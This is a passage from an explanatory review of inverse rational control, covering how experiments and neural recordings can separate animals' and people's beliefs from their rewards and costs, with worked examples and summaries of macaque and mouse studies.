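where $J(x)$ measures how precisely the senses represent stimulus $x$. Suppose an observer distinguishes vertical lines twice as finely as slanted ones, which makes $J$ four times as large. An observer with a flat prior and squared errors ($p = 2$) then looks the same as one with $p = 4$ who expects vertical lines twice as often.

Varying the noise usually breaks this tie. With 2,000 human judgments of orientation at one noise level, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst powers generally differed by less than 5. With the same number from two very different noise levels, the difference could exceed 20. Hahn and colleagues also proved that symmetric random noise in the response does not prevent identification. Their proof does not cover systematic changes in responses, such as the compressed reports of heading.

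Researchers can run such tests before collecting data. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* found in simulations that noise and the weight given to rare evidence were hard to separate, so it used a prior built from 20 pilot participants. Such a prior stabilizes the estimates, but where the data are weak, the estimates depend partly on the pilot participants. Collecting additional measurements may work better. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* improved parameter recovery by modeling response times as well as choices, even though this added parameters.

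Model recovery tests whether model comparison can distinguish rival explanations. *Bayesian Workflow for Generative Modeling in Computational Psychiatry* simulated data from each of seven models and fitted all seven to every data set. The comparison identified the correct model at a rate well above chance, but it could not have identified a model outside those seven. Researchers can also fit their preferred model to data generated by a rival model, as Sugawara and Katahira did, to see which parameter estimates the mismatch distorts.

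Simulating behavior from the fitted model can reveal patterns in the data that the model fails to reproduce. Suppose a forager follows a softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1 but acts at random on 10% of trials. It opens a box 71% of the time when the expected gain is 0.1, and 93% of the time when the gain is 0.4. A pure softmax model fitted to match the 71% predicts 97% at the higher gain, and a few hundred trials would be enough to detect the difference. But the same check would miss the error for the animal that tends to turn right, because the model with a false belief reproduces its choices exactly.

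Comparing the fitted model with a flexible predictor, such as a small recurrent neural network or one of Nicoletti and Celani's controllers, would also fail to reveal the error for this animal, because the flexible predictor would predict its choices no better than the fitted model does.

Testing predictions in a new condition can expose this kind of error, but only if the competing explanations predict different behavior there. If the researcher swaps the two boxes, the animal's choices should follow a box it has a false belief about, but not if it simply tends to turn right. Moving the maze walls did not expose the error in Shah and colleagues' worst method, which predicted moves in the new mazes well even though its reward estimates were almost worthless.

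## Experiments that separate beliefs from rewards

A change of conditions can also separate the pessimist from the animal with accurate beliefs, but some changes that look promising reveal nothing.

Both animals open a box when the true chance of food, $p$, exceeds 0.5. The accurate one believes $p$ and has an effort cost of 0.5, while the pessimist believes $0.6p$ and has a cost of 0.3. A researcher could change the task in several ways and measure the new thresholds:

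| Change | Accurate animal's threshold | Pessimist's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Food is worth twice as much | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Opening takes 40% more effort | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Opening forfeits a sure 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Doubling the food doubles the expected benefit for both animals. A heavier lid raises the accurate animal's cost from 0.5 to 0.7 and the pessimist's from 0.3 to 0.42, and $0.42/0.6$ is also 0.70. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new conditions hold under every explanation that fits the old behavior. The predictions for these two changes are simple examples, so testing them cannot show which explanation is right.

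In the last row, the researcher offers the animal a fifth of a piece of food and withdraws it if the animal opens the box. This adds the same amount to both costs instead of multiplying them. For an animal that believes the chance is $kp$ and has an effort cost of $k/2$, forfeiting an amount $e$ moves the threshold to

$$p^* = \frac{k/2 + e}{k} = \frac12 + \frac{e}{k}.$$

The less an animal trusts the box, the further its threshold moves. If the threshold rose by 0.25, $k$ would be 0.8 and the effort cost would be 0.4.

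The difference is easy to detect if the researcher picks a suitable probability of food. At $p = 0.75$, with the earlier temperatures of 0.1 and 0.06, the accurate animal opens the box 62% of the time and the pessimist 30%. This gap would reach two standard errors after about ten trials, compared with about 2,000 in the example with colored signals.

The calculation assumes that both animals value a fifth of a piece at 0.2. An accurate animal that enjoys the first bites most might value it at 0.33, which would raise its threshold to 0.83, the same as the pessimist's. The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't change the animals' beliefs. If an accurate animal inferred from the offer that the box was poor and lowered its belief by 16%, its threshold would again be 0.83. Every design below similarly assumes that the experiment changes only what the researcher means to change.

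### Priors and costs that call for the same behavior

Inverse rational control assumes that an animal has separate beliefs and rewards. The animal might instead have learned by trial and error which response works best in each situation. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, developed a way to tell these possibilities apart in people. Prior–cost metamers are different combinations of prior and cost function that have the same optimal policy. The term comes from color vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same.

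For example, a person might have to reproduce time intervals. They give their noisy measurement $m$ a weight of 0.8 and the average interval a weight of 0.2. If intervals average 800 milliseconds and the scoring favors exact answers, the best response is $0.8m + 160$. The researcher then raises the average to 900 milliseconds and changes the scoring to favor answers that are 20 milliseconds too short. The best response is now $0.8m + 180 - 20$, which is still $0.8m + 160$.

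A person who learned by trial and error has no reason to change their responses, because the old ones are still the best, but a person with separate models of the scoring and the intervals has to relearn both. If they learn the new scoring first, their responses become as much as 20 milliseconds shorter, then lengthen again as they discover that the intervals are longer. This temporary departure from the best policy indicates that they have two models.

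Sohn and Jazayeri used such transitions in two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. The results supported Bayesian learning in an interval timing task but not in a visuomotor rotation task, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand. A fitted prior may therefore describe something that people represent in one task but only summarize their learned responses in another.

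Finding no temporary departure is harder to interpret than finding one, because a person who learned the new prior and the new scoring at exactly the same speed would also show none. Halfway through the transition in the example, they would expect intervals to average 850 milliseconds and would shorten their answers by 10 milliseconds, so their response would still be $0.8m + 160$.

The researcher also has to know how noisy the person's measurements are, because the noise determines the weights. If the weights were really 0.7 and 0.3, the new best response would be 10 milliseconds longer than the old one, and even a trial-and-error learner would drift toward it. But that drift would be permanent, so it would look different from a departure followed by a return.

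Two conditions in the rat experiment of de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues have different base rates and payoffs but the same best criterion, which makes them nearly metamers. Moving a rat directly from one to the other would test whether it tracks base rates and payoffs separately. Such a test shows whether an animal has two models, but not what either one contains.

### The same agent in several environments

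Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what a change of environment can reveal about the rewards behind a sequence of choices. They assumed a softmax agent and an observer who knows its temperature, its discount factor and the transition probabilities.

Their first theorem describes what a single environment leaves open. Pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

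$$R(s,a) = \tau \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Any two reward functions that fit therefore differ only by potential-based shaping, which leaves one free number for each state.

The second theorem adds an environment with transition probabilities $\tilde T$ and discount factor $\tilde\gamma$, in which the agent has the same rewards. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

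$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in all states. The two policies then determine the rewards up to a constant, which never affects choices, or show that no single reward function fits both. In earlier work without a softmax policy, Amin and Singh could identify rewards only up to a constant and an overall scale.

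The fence between the den and the food patch satisfies the condition. In the original environment, with a temperature of 0.5, an animal at the den walks toward the patch on 67% of steps under both the original and the shaped rewards. With the fence in place, the animal remains at the den whether it walks or stays, so its choice depends only on the immediate rewards. It should walk on 40% of steps if walking has a reward of −0.2, and on 80% if walking has a reward of 0.7.

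Some changes let the observer determine only some of the animal's rewards. Suppose the animal can also walk from the den to a stream by a route the fence does not affect. The observer can now work out the reward for walking toward the patch, but still cannot tell whether the animal enjoys the walk to the stream or being there.

The size of the change between environments also matters. Cao and colleagues point out that a pair may satisfy the condition but still amplify small errors in the measured policies. If walks to the patch failed only 1% of the time instead of always, the same errors would distort the estimated difference in value between den and patch roughly 100 times as much.

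A deadline can replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if rewards stay the same over time and the session ends at a known point, changes in choices before the end can identify the rewards up to a constant. This requires that the agent can reach every state and that its possible routes differ enough. The last choice has no later consequences, so the animal at the den should again walk 40% or 80% of the time. Two-step sessions starting at the den would be enough in principle, but the observer would need many of them.

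The observer must also know what the animal gains or loses from its location at the end of the session. If an animal has the shaped rewards and also incurs a penalty of 1 for being at the patch when the session ends, it behaves exactly like the animal with the original rewards.

### When beliefs about the environments are unknown

These theorems assume that the transition probabilities are known. If the animal's internal model is mistaken, the theorems still apply as long as the observer knows the probabilities the animal assumes in both environments, but IRC is used to infer those probabilities in the first place.

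Adding environments does not solve this problem without further restrictions. In the den-and-patch task, each new environment provides two numbers, the probability of walking at the den and the probability of eating at the patch. But it also adds four unknowns, the probabilities the animal assumes of ending up at the patch after each combination of place and action.

A change that the animal doesn't notice can mislead an observer more than no change. If the animal does not realize that the fence is there, it keeps walking on 67% of steps. An observer who assumes that it knows about the fence would infer that walking is worth about 0.36 more to the animal than staying, although the animal dislikes walking.

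The fence is still useful because the observer needs to know very little about the animal's beliefs. The animal only has to understand that walking and staying now have the same result. Even if its other beliefs are wrong, its choice will show how much it minds walking. The observer can then return to the original environment and calculate how much the animal expects to gain later by walking instead of staying, which is about 0.56 here.

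That figure still combines a belief with a value. The same figure fits an animal that believes walking always gets it to the patch and one that believes walking works half the time but values the patch's advantage over the den twice as much. To separate the belief from the value, the researcher needs another change, such as a path that visibly cannot fail.

Another option is to suppose, as Reddy and colleagues did with their landing sites, that the same mistaken assumptions apply in every environment. Each new environment then adds evidence without adding unknown beliefs, as long as the animal does not revise its assumptions with practice.

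### When the situation fixes the reward

Reddy and colleagues also knew the rewards in their training tasks. Outside the laboratory, rewards can be known in professional sport. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. Anderson and colleagues assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also restricted the beliefs to a family with limited parameters, because knowing the reward is not enough on its own to infer them.

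An invented server shows how this can work. Suppose the server expects to win about 60% of points, and thinks that aiming wide increases this chance by the same small amount $\Delta$ at every score. At deuce, when the score is level and a player needs two points in a row to win, winning the next point instead of losing it raises the chance of winning the game by 46 percentage points. At 40–0, it raises it by only 5. If $S$ is this difference and $e$ is any extra effort of serving wide, the log odds of serving wide are

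$$\frac{\Delta S - e}{\tau}.$$

A server who finds both serves equally easy and serves wide 70% of the time at deuce should serve wide only 52% of the time at 40–0. If the server still serves wide 70% of the time, the preference probably has little to do with winning the point. Changing the score therefore changes how much the belief matters but not the effort, much as the sure offer of food changed what the animal gave up by opening the box.

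Even when the reward is known, one ambiguity remains in this example. A server who thinks serving wide wins four more points in a hundred may behave just like one who thinks it wins eight more but who chooses twice as erratically.

The assumption about rewards is more plausible here than for most animals, since professionals have strong reasons to want to win. But a server may save energy for later games, or vary direction to be less predictable. If the opponent starts to expect wide serves, $\Delta$ changes during the match. Researchers who leave this out of the model could mistake a sensible effort to be unpredictable for a belief that both directions work equally well.

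### Using an estimate in another task

If an estimated belief really is a belief, it should help explain behavior in other tasks that depend on it. The researcher could replace the heavy lid with one that takes no effort to open, and offer the animal a guaranteed 0.3 pieces of food for leaving the box shut. The accurate animal should now open the box when $p$ exceeds 0.3. The pessimist should still wait until $p$ exceeds 0.5, because removing the effort doesn't change its pessimistic belief.

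Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) made a comparison of this kind with faces in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*. Their method, cognitive tomography, reconstructs a person's prior over stimuli that vary in several dimensions. People judged faces in two very different tasks, one about familiarity and the other about picking the odd one out. The inferred priors were complex and differed greatly between people, but each person's prior was the same in both tasks.

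The match between the two tasks is more convincing because people's priors differed. If everyone had the same prior, or if the method always produced similar answers, matching results would mean little. It is also unlikely that a quirk in one person's responses to the first task would look like the same complex prior in the second.

Still, both estimates could contain the same error. If a researcher misjudges how well someone can distinguish certain faces, that mistake may distort the inferred prior in both tasks. Similarly, an animal that dislikes opening lids would look pessimistic across tasks that involve lids if the researcher underestimated that dislike. A good transfer test therefore keeps the belief relevant but changes the costs and perceptual demands whose effects could be mistaken for it.

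Researchers can apply the same logic to rewards. *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* describes an experiment in which eight people guided a cursor to a target under three kinds of dynamics: linear, nonlinear, and nonlinear with noise. The researchers inferred how each person traded effort against reward from the linear setting, then used that cost function to predict the person's behavior in the other two.

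People had little difficulty with the task, but as the settings became harder, they succeeded less often and their strategies differed more. An easy task may therefore hide differences between people that matter elsewhere. The predictions assumed that people kept the same costs and acted optimally under them in each new setting. If a prediction failed, either assumption could be wrong, because a person who misunderstood the nonlinear dynamics could deviate from the prediction even if their costs had not changed.

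### Changing the value of the food

Researchers who study animal learning have long used outcome devaluation to lower the value of a reward without changing what the animal has learned about how to get it. For example, an animal learns to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar water. The researcher then lets it eat pellets until it is full, or pairs the pellets with illness, and observes which lever it presses. The levers deliver nothing during the test, so the animal cannot learn from new outcomes. If it now avoids the pellet lever, it must know which lever leads to pellets and take their lower value into account.

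An animal may keep pressing out of a habit that no longer depends on the outcome, and a researcher using IRC could mistake the habit for a continued liking for pellets.

With only one kind of food, devaluation cannot distinguish the pessimistic animal from the accurate one. If the food loses a fifth of its value, both animals' thresholds rise from 0.50 to 0.63, for the same reason that doubling the food lowered them equally.

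Testing with two foods provides more information. Let $b_1$ be the probability the animal assigns to the first lever delivering pellets, and $b_2$ the probability it assigns to the second delivering sugar water. In a softmax model that considers only the present step, lowering the value of pellets by $d$ reduces the log odds of choosing the first lever by $b_1 d/\tau$. Lowering the value of sugar water by the same amount, in a separate test, raises those log odds by $b_2 d/\tau$. The ratio of the sizes of these changes is $b_1/b_2$, regardless of the effort needed to press each lever. A ratio of 2 means the animal thinks its chance of getting pellets from the first lever is twice its chance of getting sugar water from the second. An animal that underestimates both chances by the same proportion would give the same ratio as one that estimates them correctly.

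This calculation requires two devaluations of equal size, which are difficult to arrange. A full animal may also become less active or less willing to work, so devaluation could change how much the animal dislikes effort as well as how much it values food. The second lever helps researchers check for this, because general sluggishness should reduce pressing on both levers. The animal may also learn from the empty levers that food no longer comes, so researchers keep the test short and compare devalued animals with others that face the same empty levers.

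Devaluing the food may also fail to distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. If devaluation lowers the reward for eating by 1 in both cases, from 1 to 0 in the original and from 0 to −1 in the shaped, the animal's choices are the same under both, because adding the same amount to both sets of rewards leaves the shaping difference between them unchanged. The choices could differ if the shaped reward for eating stayed at 0. The animal with the original rewards would then have no reason to leave the den, while the one with the shaped rewards might keep going because it enjoys walking. The fence distinguishes the two sets of rewards because it changes where an action leads.

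### A second measure of belief

A researcher can also look for a second response that depends on the same belief but on different costs, such as the monkeys' gaze in the firefly task or a wager. In a wager, the animal could choose between a box that opens without effort and a lottery that gives the same food with a displayed chance $q$. It should choose the box when it believes the chance of finding food there exceeds $q$. The value of the food does not affect the choice, since it is the same in both options. If the box's true chance is 0.5, the accurate animal switches at $q = 0.5$ and the pessimist at $q = 0.3$.

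The animal has to understand and believe the displayed probabilities. If a pessimistic animal scaled down every probability by the same factor, say 0.6, including the displayed ones, it would compare $0.6p$ with $0.6q$ and its beliefs would look perfectly accurate.

How long an animal waits for a delayed reward can also reveal its confidence. Suppose a correct choice brings a reward worth 1 after a random delay, with a constant chance $h$ per second, while a wrong choice brings nothing. Each second of waiting has a cost of $c$. As time passes without a reward, the animal should become less confident that it chose correctly, and it should give up when the expected gain from another moment no longer covers the cost. If its initial confidence is $b$, it gives up after

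$$t^* = \frac{1}{h}\left[\ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{c}{h-c}\right].$$

With an average delay of 5 seconds and a waiting cost of 0.02 per second, an animal that is 70% confident waits about 15 seconds. An animal that is 84% confident and has twice the waiting cost also waits about 15 seconds. A single waiting time, like a single threshold, therefore can't separate belief from cost.

Comparing one animal's waits at different confidence levels cancels out the effect of cost. At either cost, the animal waits 6.8 seconds longer when it is 90% confident than when it is 70% confident, because the second logarithm is the same at both confidence levels. This works only if the cost of waiting is the same in both kinds of trial. The researcher also has to know the delay the animal expects. If the animal expects rewards to take twice as long as the researcher assumes, the difference in waiting time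 doubles, and its confidence will seem to vary more than it does.

People may also use different information to report their confidence than to make the choice itself. In *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026) asked people whether a noisy pattern was rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from 45 degrees, and whether their confidence was high or low. They used ten orientations and three levels of noise. In some blocks of 120 trials the orientations came from a uniform distribution, and in others from a distribution with only two possible values. People knew which distribution applied.

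The distribution of tilts should not affect the decision in this task, because clockwise and counterclockwise remain equally likely, but it should strongly affect confidence. Suppose a person perceives a clockwise tilt of 4 degrees, with a standard error of 4 degrees. They should be 84% confident that the tilt is clockwise if tilts are spread evenly over a wide range, 73% confident if the only possible tilts are 2 degrees either way, and 98% confident if the only possible tilts are 8 degrees either way.

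People's decisions closely matched the Bayesian prediction, but their confidence reports seemed to ignore the distribution of orientations. Someone who took these reports as a direct measure of belief might conclude that people did not know which orientations to expect, although they knew the distributions well.

People may have used the prior but changed what they meant by "high" confidence from one block to the next. That could hide the prior's effect at a single noise level, but the effect would be harder to hide across several levels, because the two priors predict different changes with noise. For a fixed level of confidence, doubling the noise should double the tilt a person needs to perceive when the range of possible tilts is wide, but quadruple it when only two tilts are possible.

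This task gave people no reason to use the prior in their decisions, so the result does not show that they would ignore it when it mattered. Before using confidence to estimate the beliefs behind choices, a researcher should test choices and confidence in a task where the prior ought to change both. If people shift their choices toward the more common orientation but their confidence stays the same, the researcher cannot use one response to correct estimates based on the other.

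## Finding inferred beliefs in neural activity

Researchers have also looked for beliefs in the brain. They can compare neural activity with a sound or a movement because they can measure both. Pitkow said in Rice University's account that researchers studying cognition had nothing similar to compare with their recordings. They could use the beliefs that inverse rational control infers from behavior for this comparison.

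### Encoding, recoding and decoding

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* proposes comparing an animal's inferred beliefs with its neural activity in three ways:

- Encoding: the activity carries the inferred belief.
- Recoding: the activity changes over time as the belief should.
- Decoding: the activity predicts the animal's actions through the belief.

*How the brain might work* (2017) used the same three terms in an earlier theory. "Decoding" here means the brain's step from belief to action, whereas a "decoder" is a statistical tool researchers use to estimate a variable from neural activity.

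A simple version of the method uses a linear decoder. If $r_t$ is the list of firing rates at time $t$, the decoded belief is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

$$\hat b_t = w^\top r_t + w_0.$$

The researcher chooses the weights on neural activity that best reproduce the belief inferred from behavior, then tests whether the activity encodes that belief by checking the weights on data left out of the fit.

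To test recoding, the researcher checks whether the decoded belief follows the agent's own update rule. While the forager with correct rates waits at its single box, its belief should go from $b$ to $0.85b + 0.10$ at each step. The mistaken forager assumes that food comes and goes twice as fast, so its belief should go from $b$ to $0.70b + 0.20$.

To test decoding, the researcher predicts the animal's actions from $\hat b_t$, then adds the rest of the neural activity as a predictor. If the predictions improve, either the inferred belief is wrong or something else, such as a habit, also influences the animal's actions.

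Many patterns of neural activity could represent the same belief. An illustration of the method shows all possible patterns as a cube, the patterns consistent with one sequence of thoughts as a ribbon inside it, and a single pattern as a line on the ribbon. Pitkow's criterion is that the modeled thoughts and their neural representation should change in parallel.

The researcher also has to assume how neurons represent a belief. In his interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Pitkow called this assumption a linking hypothesis and said the brain could use probabilities, their logarithms or random samples, among other possibilities. The choice matters because raising a belief from 0.89 to 0.99 changes its log odds about six times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60, although the change in probability is the same.

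### The test on an artificial network

Wu and colleagues tried the framework on an artificial neural network. According to Pitkow's 2020 seminar abstract, they trained the network on a generalized version of a widely used foraging task, inferred its rational thoughts from its behavior, and recovered the neural properties that implemented them. The task required integrating evidence, remembering earlier progress and planning the next moves. HealthExec quotes the researchers as saying that they recovered the agent's internal model and preferences and "found neural computations consistent with that rational model."

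Baylor College of Medicine's *AI provides clues to understand how we think* describes this work as a theoretical study. An artificial network is an easier case because researchers can record every unit. With real animals, they typically record a few dozen neurons at once and don't know which other brain areas contribute to the decision.

Finding a belief in a network also does not show that the network computes beliefs separately from rewards. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* describes networks trained only to estimate value. A decoder could still recover the task's hidden state from their activity, almost as accurately as from ideal Bayesian beliefs and much more accurately than from the activity of untrained networks. The untrained networks are an important control because even random connections preserve some information about recent observations.

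### Can neural activity reveal the scale of a belief?

Linearly decoding a belief from neural activity cannot show whether an animal believes the true chance of food, $p$, or is the pessimist that believes $0.6p$. If some neurons' activity is proportional to $p$, it is also proportional to $0.6p$, and multiplying all the decoder's weights by 0.6 turns a decoder for $p$ into a decoder for $0.6p$.

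In the box without colors, recoding does not help, and neural activity leaves the same ambiguity as the animal's choices. This is because the pessimist's belief goes from $b$ to $0.85b + 0.06$, which is the correct forager's rule on a smaller scale.

Recoding can still distinguish the forager's mistaken belief from the true chance of food. Over the first four steps after the forager empties the box, the two have a correlation of 0.996, so a decoder trained on either one would find the other almost equally well. But at each step, the decoded value keeps 0.70 of its previous value if the activity carries the mistaken belief, and 0.85 if it carries the true chance. This holds whatever the decoder's scale, and even if the researcher trained it on the true chance.

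Noise can hide this difference because random errors in the decoded values make each value look less dependent on the previous one. If such errors account for about 18% of the variance, a forager with correct rates will appear to keep only 0.70. The researcher therefore has to estimate the decoder's noise separately.

One way to set the scale is to record activity when the animal's belief is known. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second when the animal sees that the box is empty and 30 times a second when it sees food inside. If firing increases linearly with belief, then at a true chance of 0.5 the neuron should fire 20 times a second in the accurate animal and 16 in the pessimist. But the neuron could also fire 16 times a second in an accurate animal if firing rises slowly at low beliefs and faster at high ones.

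Colored signals can also help distinguish the two animals' beliefs. After a long wait, the accurate forager believes there is a two-thirds chance of food, and the pessimist believes there is a 40% chance. A red signal like the earlier one raises these beliefs to 75% and 50%. Suppose the researcher measures firing relative to its level just after the box was emptied. If firing is linear in belief, this measure should rise by an eighth in the accurate forager and by a quarter in the pessimist. But if the neurons represent log odds, the signal adds 0.41 to the log odds in both animals, so this change would not distinguish them. Neural data can therefore help identify beliefs, but only if the researcher has tested a linking hypothesis about how firing relates to belief.

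### Parietal neurons during steering

Most of the relevant animal recordings come from the firefly task, in which macaques steer to a hidden target. In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2023) recorded from electrodes implanted in area 7a of three macaques. This area receives information about self-motion and projects to the hippocampal formation. The researchers analyzed mainly 244 neurons from each monkey's best session.

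They trained a separate linear decoder for each variable, including speed, hand movement and the distance and direction to the target. On trials not used for training, the correlation between decoded and true values was 0.66 on average for distance and direction, 0.77 for speed and turning, and 0.74 for hand movement.

The decoder was trained to estimate the true distance to the target, not a belief from a fitted internal model, so the evidence about belief comes from its errors. When monkeys stopped too early, the decoder had typically underestimated the distance by 13 centimeters, and when they went too far, it had typically overestimated it by 11. From these errors alone, the researchers could tell the two kinds of trial apart with 69% accuracy. We would expect this pattern if the neural activity carried the monkey's belief, because a monkey that thinks the target is nearer than it is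 should stop too soon.

A signal for slowing down could produce the same pattern. Monkeys usually slow down near the target, so a decoder would learn to treat slowing as a sign that the target is close. On a trial where the monkey stops half a meter short, this decoder would also underestimate the distance. The researchers fit each neuron's activity with a model that accounted for speed, hand movement and gaze, and 37% of neurons were still tuned to target distance or direction. But the decoder estimated distance without holding the other variables fixed. A stronger test would be to predict the stopping error from activity early in the journey, among trials with similar speeds.

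Errors in decoded speed and turning also correlated with errors in decoded distance (0.15) and direction (0.26), as expected if the brain works out position from its estimate of movement. Two decoders that rely on the same neurons would share some errors anyway, so the researchers built pairs of random decoders with the same overlap. Errors were more strongly correlated between the real decoders than between the random ones (p = 0.008). The researchers acknowledge that both kinds of information could still come from another brain area.

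With two of the monkeys, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also made the ground texture sparser, changed the joystick gain, or pushed them off course. The neurons' tuning to speed and hand movement stayed relatively stable, but their tuning to the target's position and the interactions between neurons changed. On a scale where 1 means perfectly stable, tuning to the target's position scored 0.72 with the sparser texture, 0.53 with the pushes and 0.47 with the changed joystick gain.

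The researchers suggest that the interactions between neurons contain the monkey's internal model, which has to change when the task does. They found a similar pattern in an artificial network of 100 units that learned to steer. Its units became tuned to distance even though the network wasn't trained to keep track of it. After a change in joystick gain or a push, the network's internal connections had to be retrained for it to perform as well as before, and this altered its tuning to position but not to speed.

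A mistaken belief might explain part of the change in the monkeys' neurons more simply. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a monkey with a doubled joystick gain felt only three quarters of the distance it traveled. Suppose its target is 3 meters away. After traveling 2 meters, it feels it has covered 1.5 and believes that 1.5 remain, when only 1 does. A neuron that fires most when the monkey believes the target is 1.5 meters away would appear to have shifted its preferred distance to 1 meter, even though its relationship to the monkey's belief hadn't changed.

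This account also fits the smaller effect of the sparser texture, which made the monkeys less accurate without giving them a new bias as large as the joystick's. It does not directly explain the altered interactions between neurons, although shared information about belief might appear as an interaction in a model that uses the wrong distance. Researchers could test the account with an IRC fit by plotting each neuron's activity against the monkey's inferred belief about distance, instead of the true distance, and checking whether the tuning became stable.

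Refitting a decoder can hide the same problem. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* measures the accuracy of artificial agents' beliefs at each joystick gain by how well linear regression recovers the agents' true location from their networks' activity. If researchers refit the regression at each gain, an agent that always underestimates the distance it has traveled by a quarter could still get a perfect score, because the regression would correct the scale.

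### Comparing sensory, parietal and frontal areas

In *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices*, Noel, Balzani and colleagues (2022) recorded from three macaques performing the same task. They compared 231 neurons in MSTd, a sensory area that responds to visual motion, with 3,200 in area 7a and 823 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They fitted a model that predicted each neuron's firing from 17 variables at once, rather than using a decoder. The variables included speed, eye position, the time of stopping, and the true distance and angle from the start and to the target.

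Neurons tuned to distances and angles were most common in the prefrontal cortex, where 31% to 58% of neurons responded to each variable. They were also present in MSTd, which researchers had traditionally considered purely sensory. About half of the area 7a neurons tuned to target distance preferred targets within roughly 30 centimeters, while those in MSTd and the prefrontal cortex mostly preferred targets 2 to 4 meters away.

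Fitting all the variables together makes it less likely that a neuron appears tuned to distance only because it responds to slowing down or to gaze. The researchers also recorded from area 7a while monkeys passively watched the same scenes, and found fewer neurons tuned to the task variables. They had no passive recordings from the other two areas.

The 2022 study used gaze as its measure of belief. In sessions where more neurons in MSTd interacted with neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys' eyes followed the hidden target more closely ($r^2 = 0.63$), but the proportion of rewarded trials was not higher. The result connects the two areas to how monkeys track the target with their eyes, but not directly to the belief that determines where they stop.

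In *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity*, Noel, Balzani and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same neural code works when monkeys can see little of their own movement. Three macaques used a joystick to steer over ground with either 5 or 0.1 texture elements per square meter. With the sparse texture, they had to rely more on what they knew about the joystick. The researchers recorded from 240 neurons in MSTd, 2,647 in area 7a and 445 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

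A decoder trained to estimate target distance at one texture density can work at the other only if neurons represent distance similarly at both. Decoders for the prefrontal cortex did work at the other density, but they failed when the researchers removed the statistical dependencies between neurons. Removing these dependencies in area 7a did not have this effect. The interactions between prefrontal neurons changed with texture density, and the more they changed, the less the monkeys' performance suffered from the missing visual information.

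This is a good control for visual input, since a decoder that depended on optic flow should fail when most of the flow disappears. It is a weaker test of belief, because the variable the paper calls a belief was again the true distance, and the monkeys' beliefs probably stayed close to it. The slope relating their stopping distance to target distance was 0.85 with the dense texture and 0.79 with the sparse one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changing the joystick gain would separate belief from true distance more.

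### Prefrontal neurons during foraging

Shahidi and colleagues wirelessly recorded 1,323 single neurons and small groups of neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of their two freely moving macaques over 30 sessions. They wanted to know whether the activity represented two quantities that could help the monkeys predict food: the time since the last press and the reward ratio, which is the current box's share of recent rewards.

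The researchers used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of neural activity and of task variables that correlate most strongly with each other. This reduced the activity of dozens of neurons to a few numbers. These numbers predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true task variables did, and as well as the full neural activity did.

If a monkey has waited 10 seconds but feels that it has waited 12, its sense of time should predict its next press better than a clock. And if it bases its presses on the compressed estimate, the rest of its neural activity should add little to the prediction, as the decoding test requires. But neural activity could also predict presses better than the clock because it reflects readiness to press. The full activity may also have offered no advantage because a model with more inputs is harder to fit with limited data.

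The decoded variables were not beliefs from a fitted internal model. A monkey's belief about food depends on the average delay it assumes as well as its sense of time. After waiting 15 seconds, it should believe there is a 78% chance of food if it assumes an average delay of 10 seconds, but only a 39% chance if it assumes 30. Researchers would have to estimate the assumed delay by fitting an IRC model.

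### Switching off parts of the cortex

Recording neural activity cannot show that an animal uses it. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* provides causal evidence from mice, in the task where only one of two sites is active at a time. In the main version, the active site gave a reward on 90% of tries, and each try there had a 30% chance of making the other site active. With these settings, a failure right after a reward lowers the chance that the site will be active on the next try from 70% to 13%, no matter how many rewards came earlier.

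Early in training, 18 mice tolerated more failures at a site after collecting more rewards there. By days 10 to 12, the number of rewards no longer affected how many failures they tolerated, as we would expect from mice that infer which site is active. The researchers then used optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, to inactivate parts of the frontal cortex in trained mice. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex made the mice return to the simpler strategy of adding up rewards and failures. Inactivating the anterior cingulate cortex made them leave later but did not disrupt their inference.

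This difference matters for separating beliefs from costs. A barrier between the sites, which raised the average travel time from 1.9 to 2.7 seconds, made mice tolerate an average of 0.42 more failures before leaving, presumably because the longer trip made leaving less worthwhile and not because their beliefs had changed. Inactivating the anterior cingulate cortex could likewise have changed how much evidence the mice needed before leaving, but it could also have made each failure count for less. A delay alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

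The study compared two strategies and did not decode a belief from neurons. It shows that this kind of inference needs the orbitofrontal cortex, but not that the region stores the belief. The region might instead provide information that another area uses to compute the belief. The result can also depend on how the region is disabled. In earlier work, removing the orbitofrontal cortex made monkeys worse at adjusting when the rewarded option changed, but chemical lesions that spared nerve fibers passing through the area did not.

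### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

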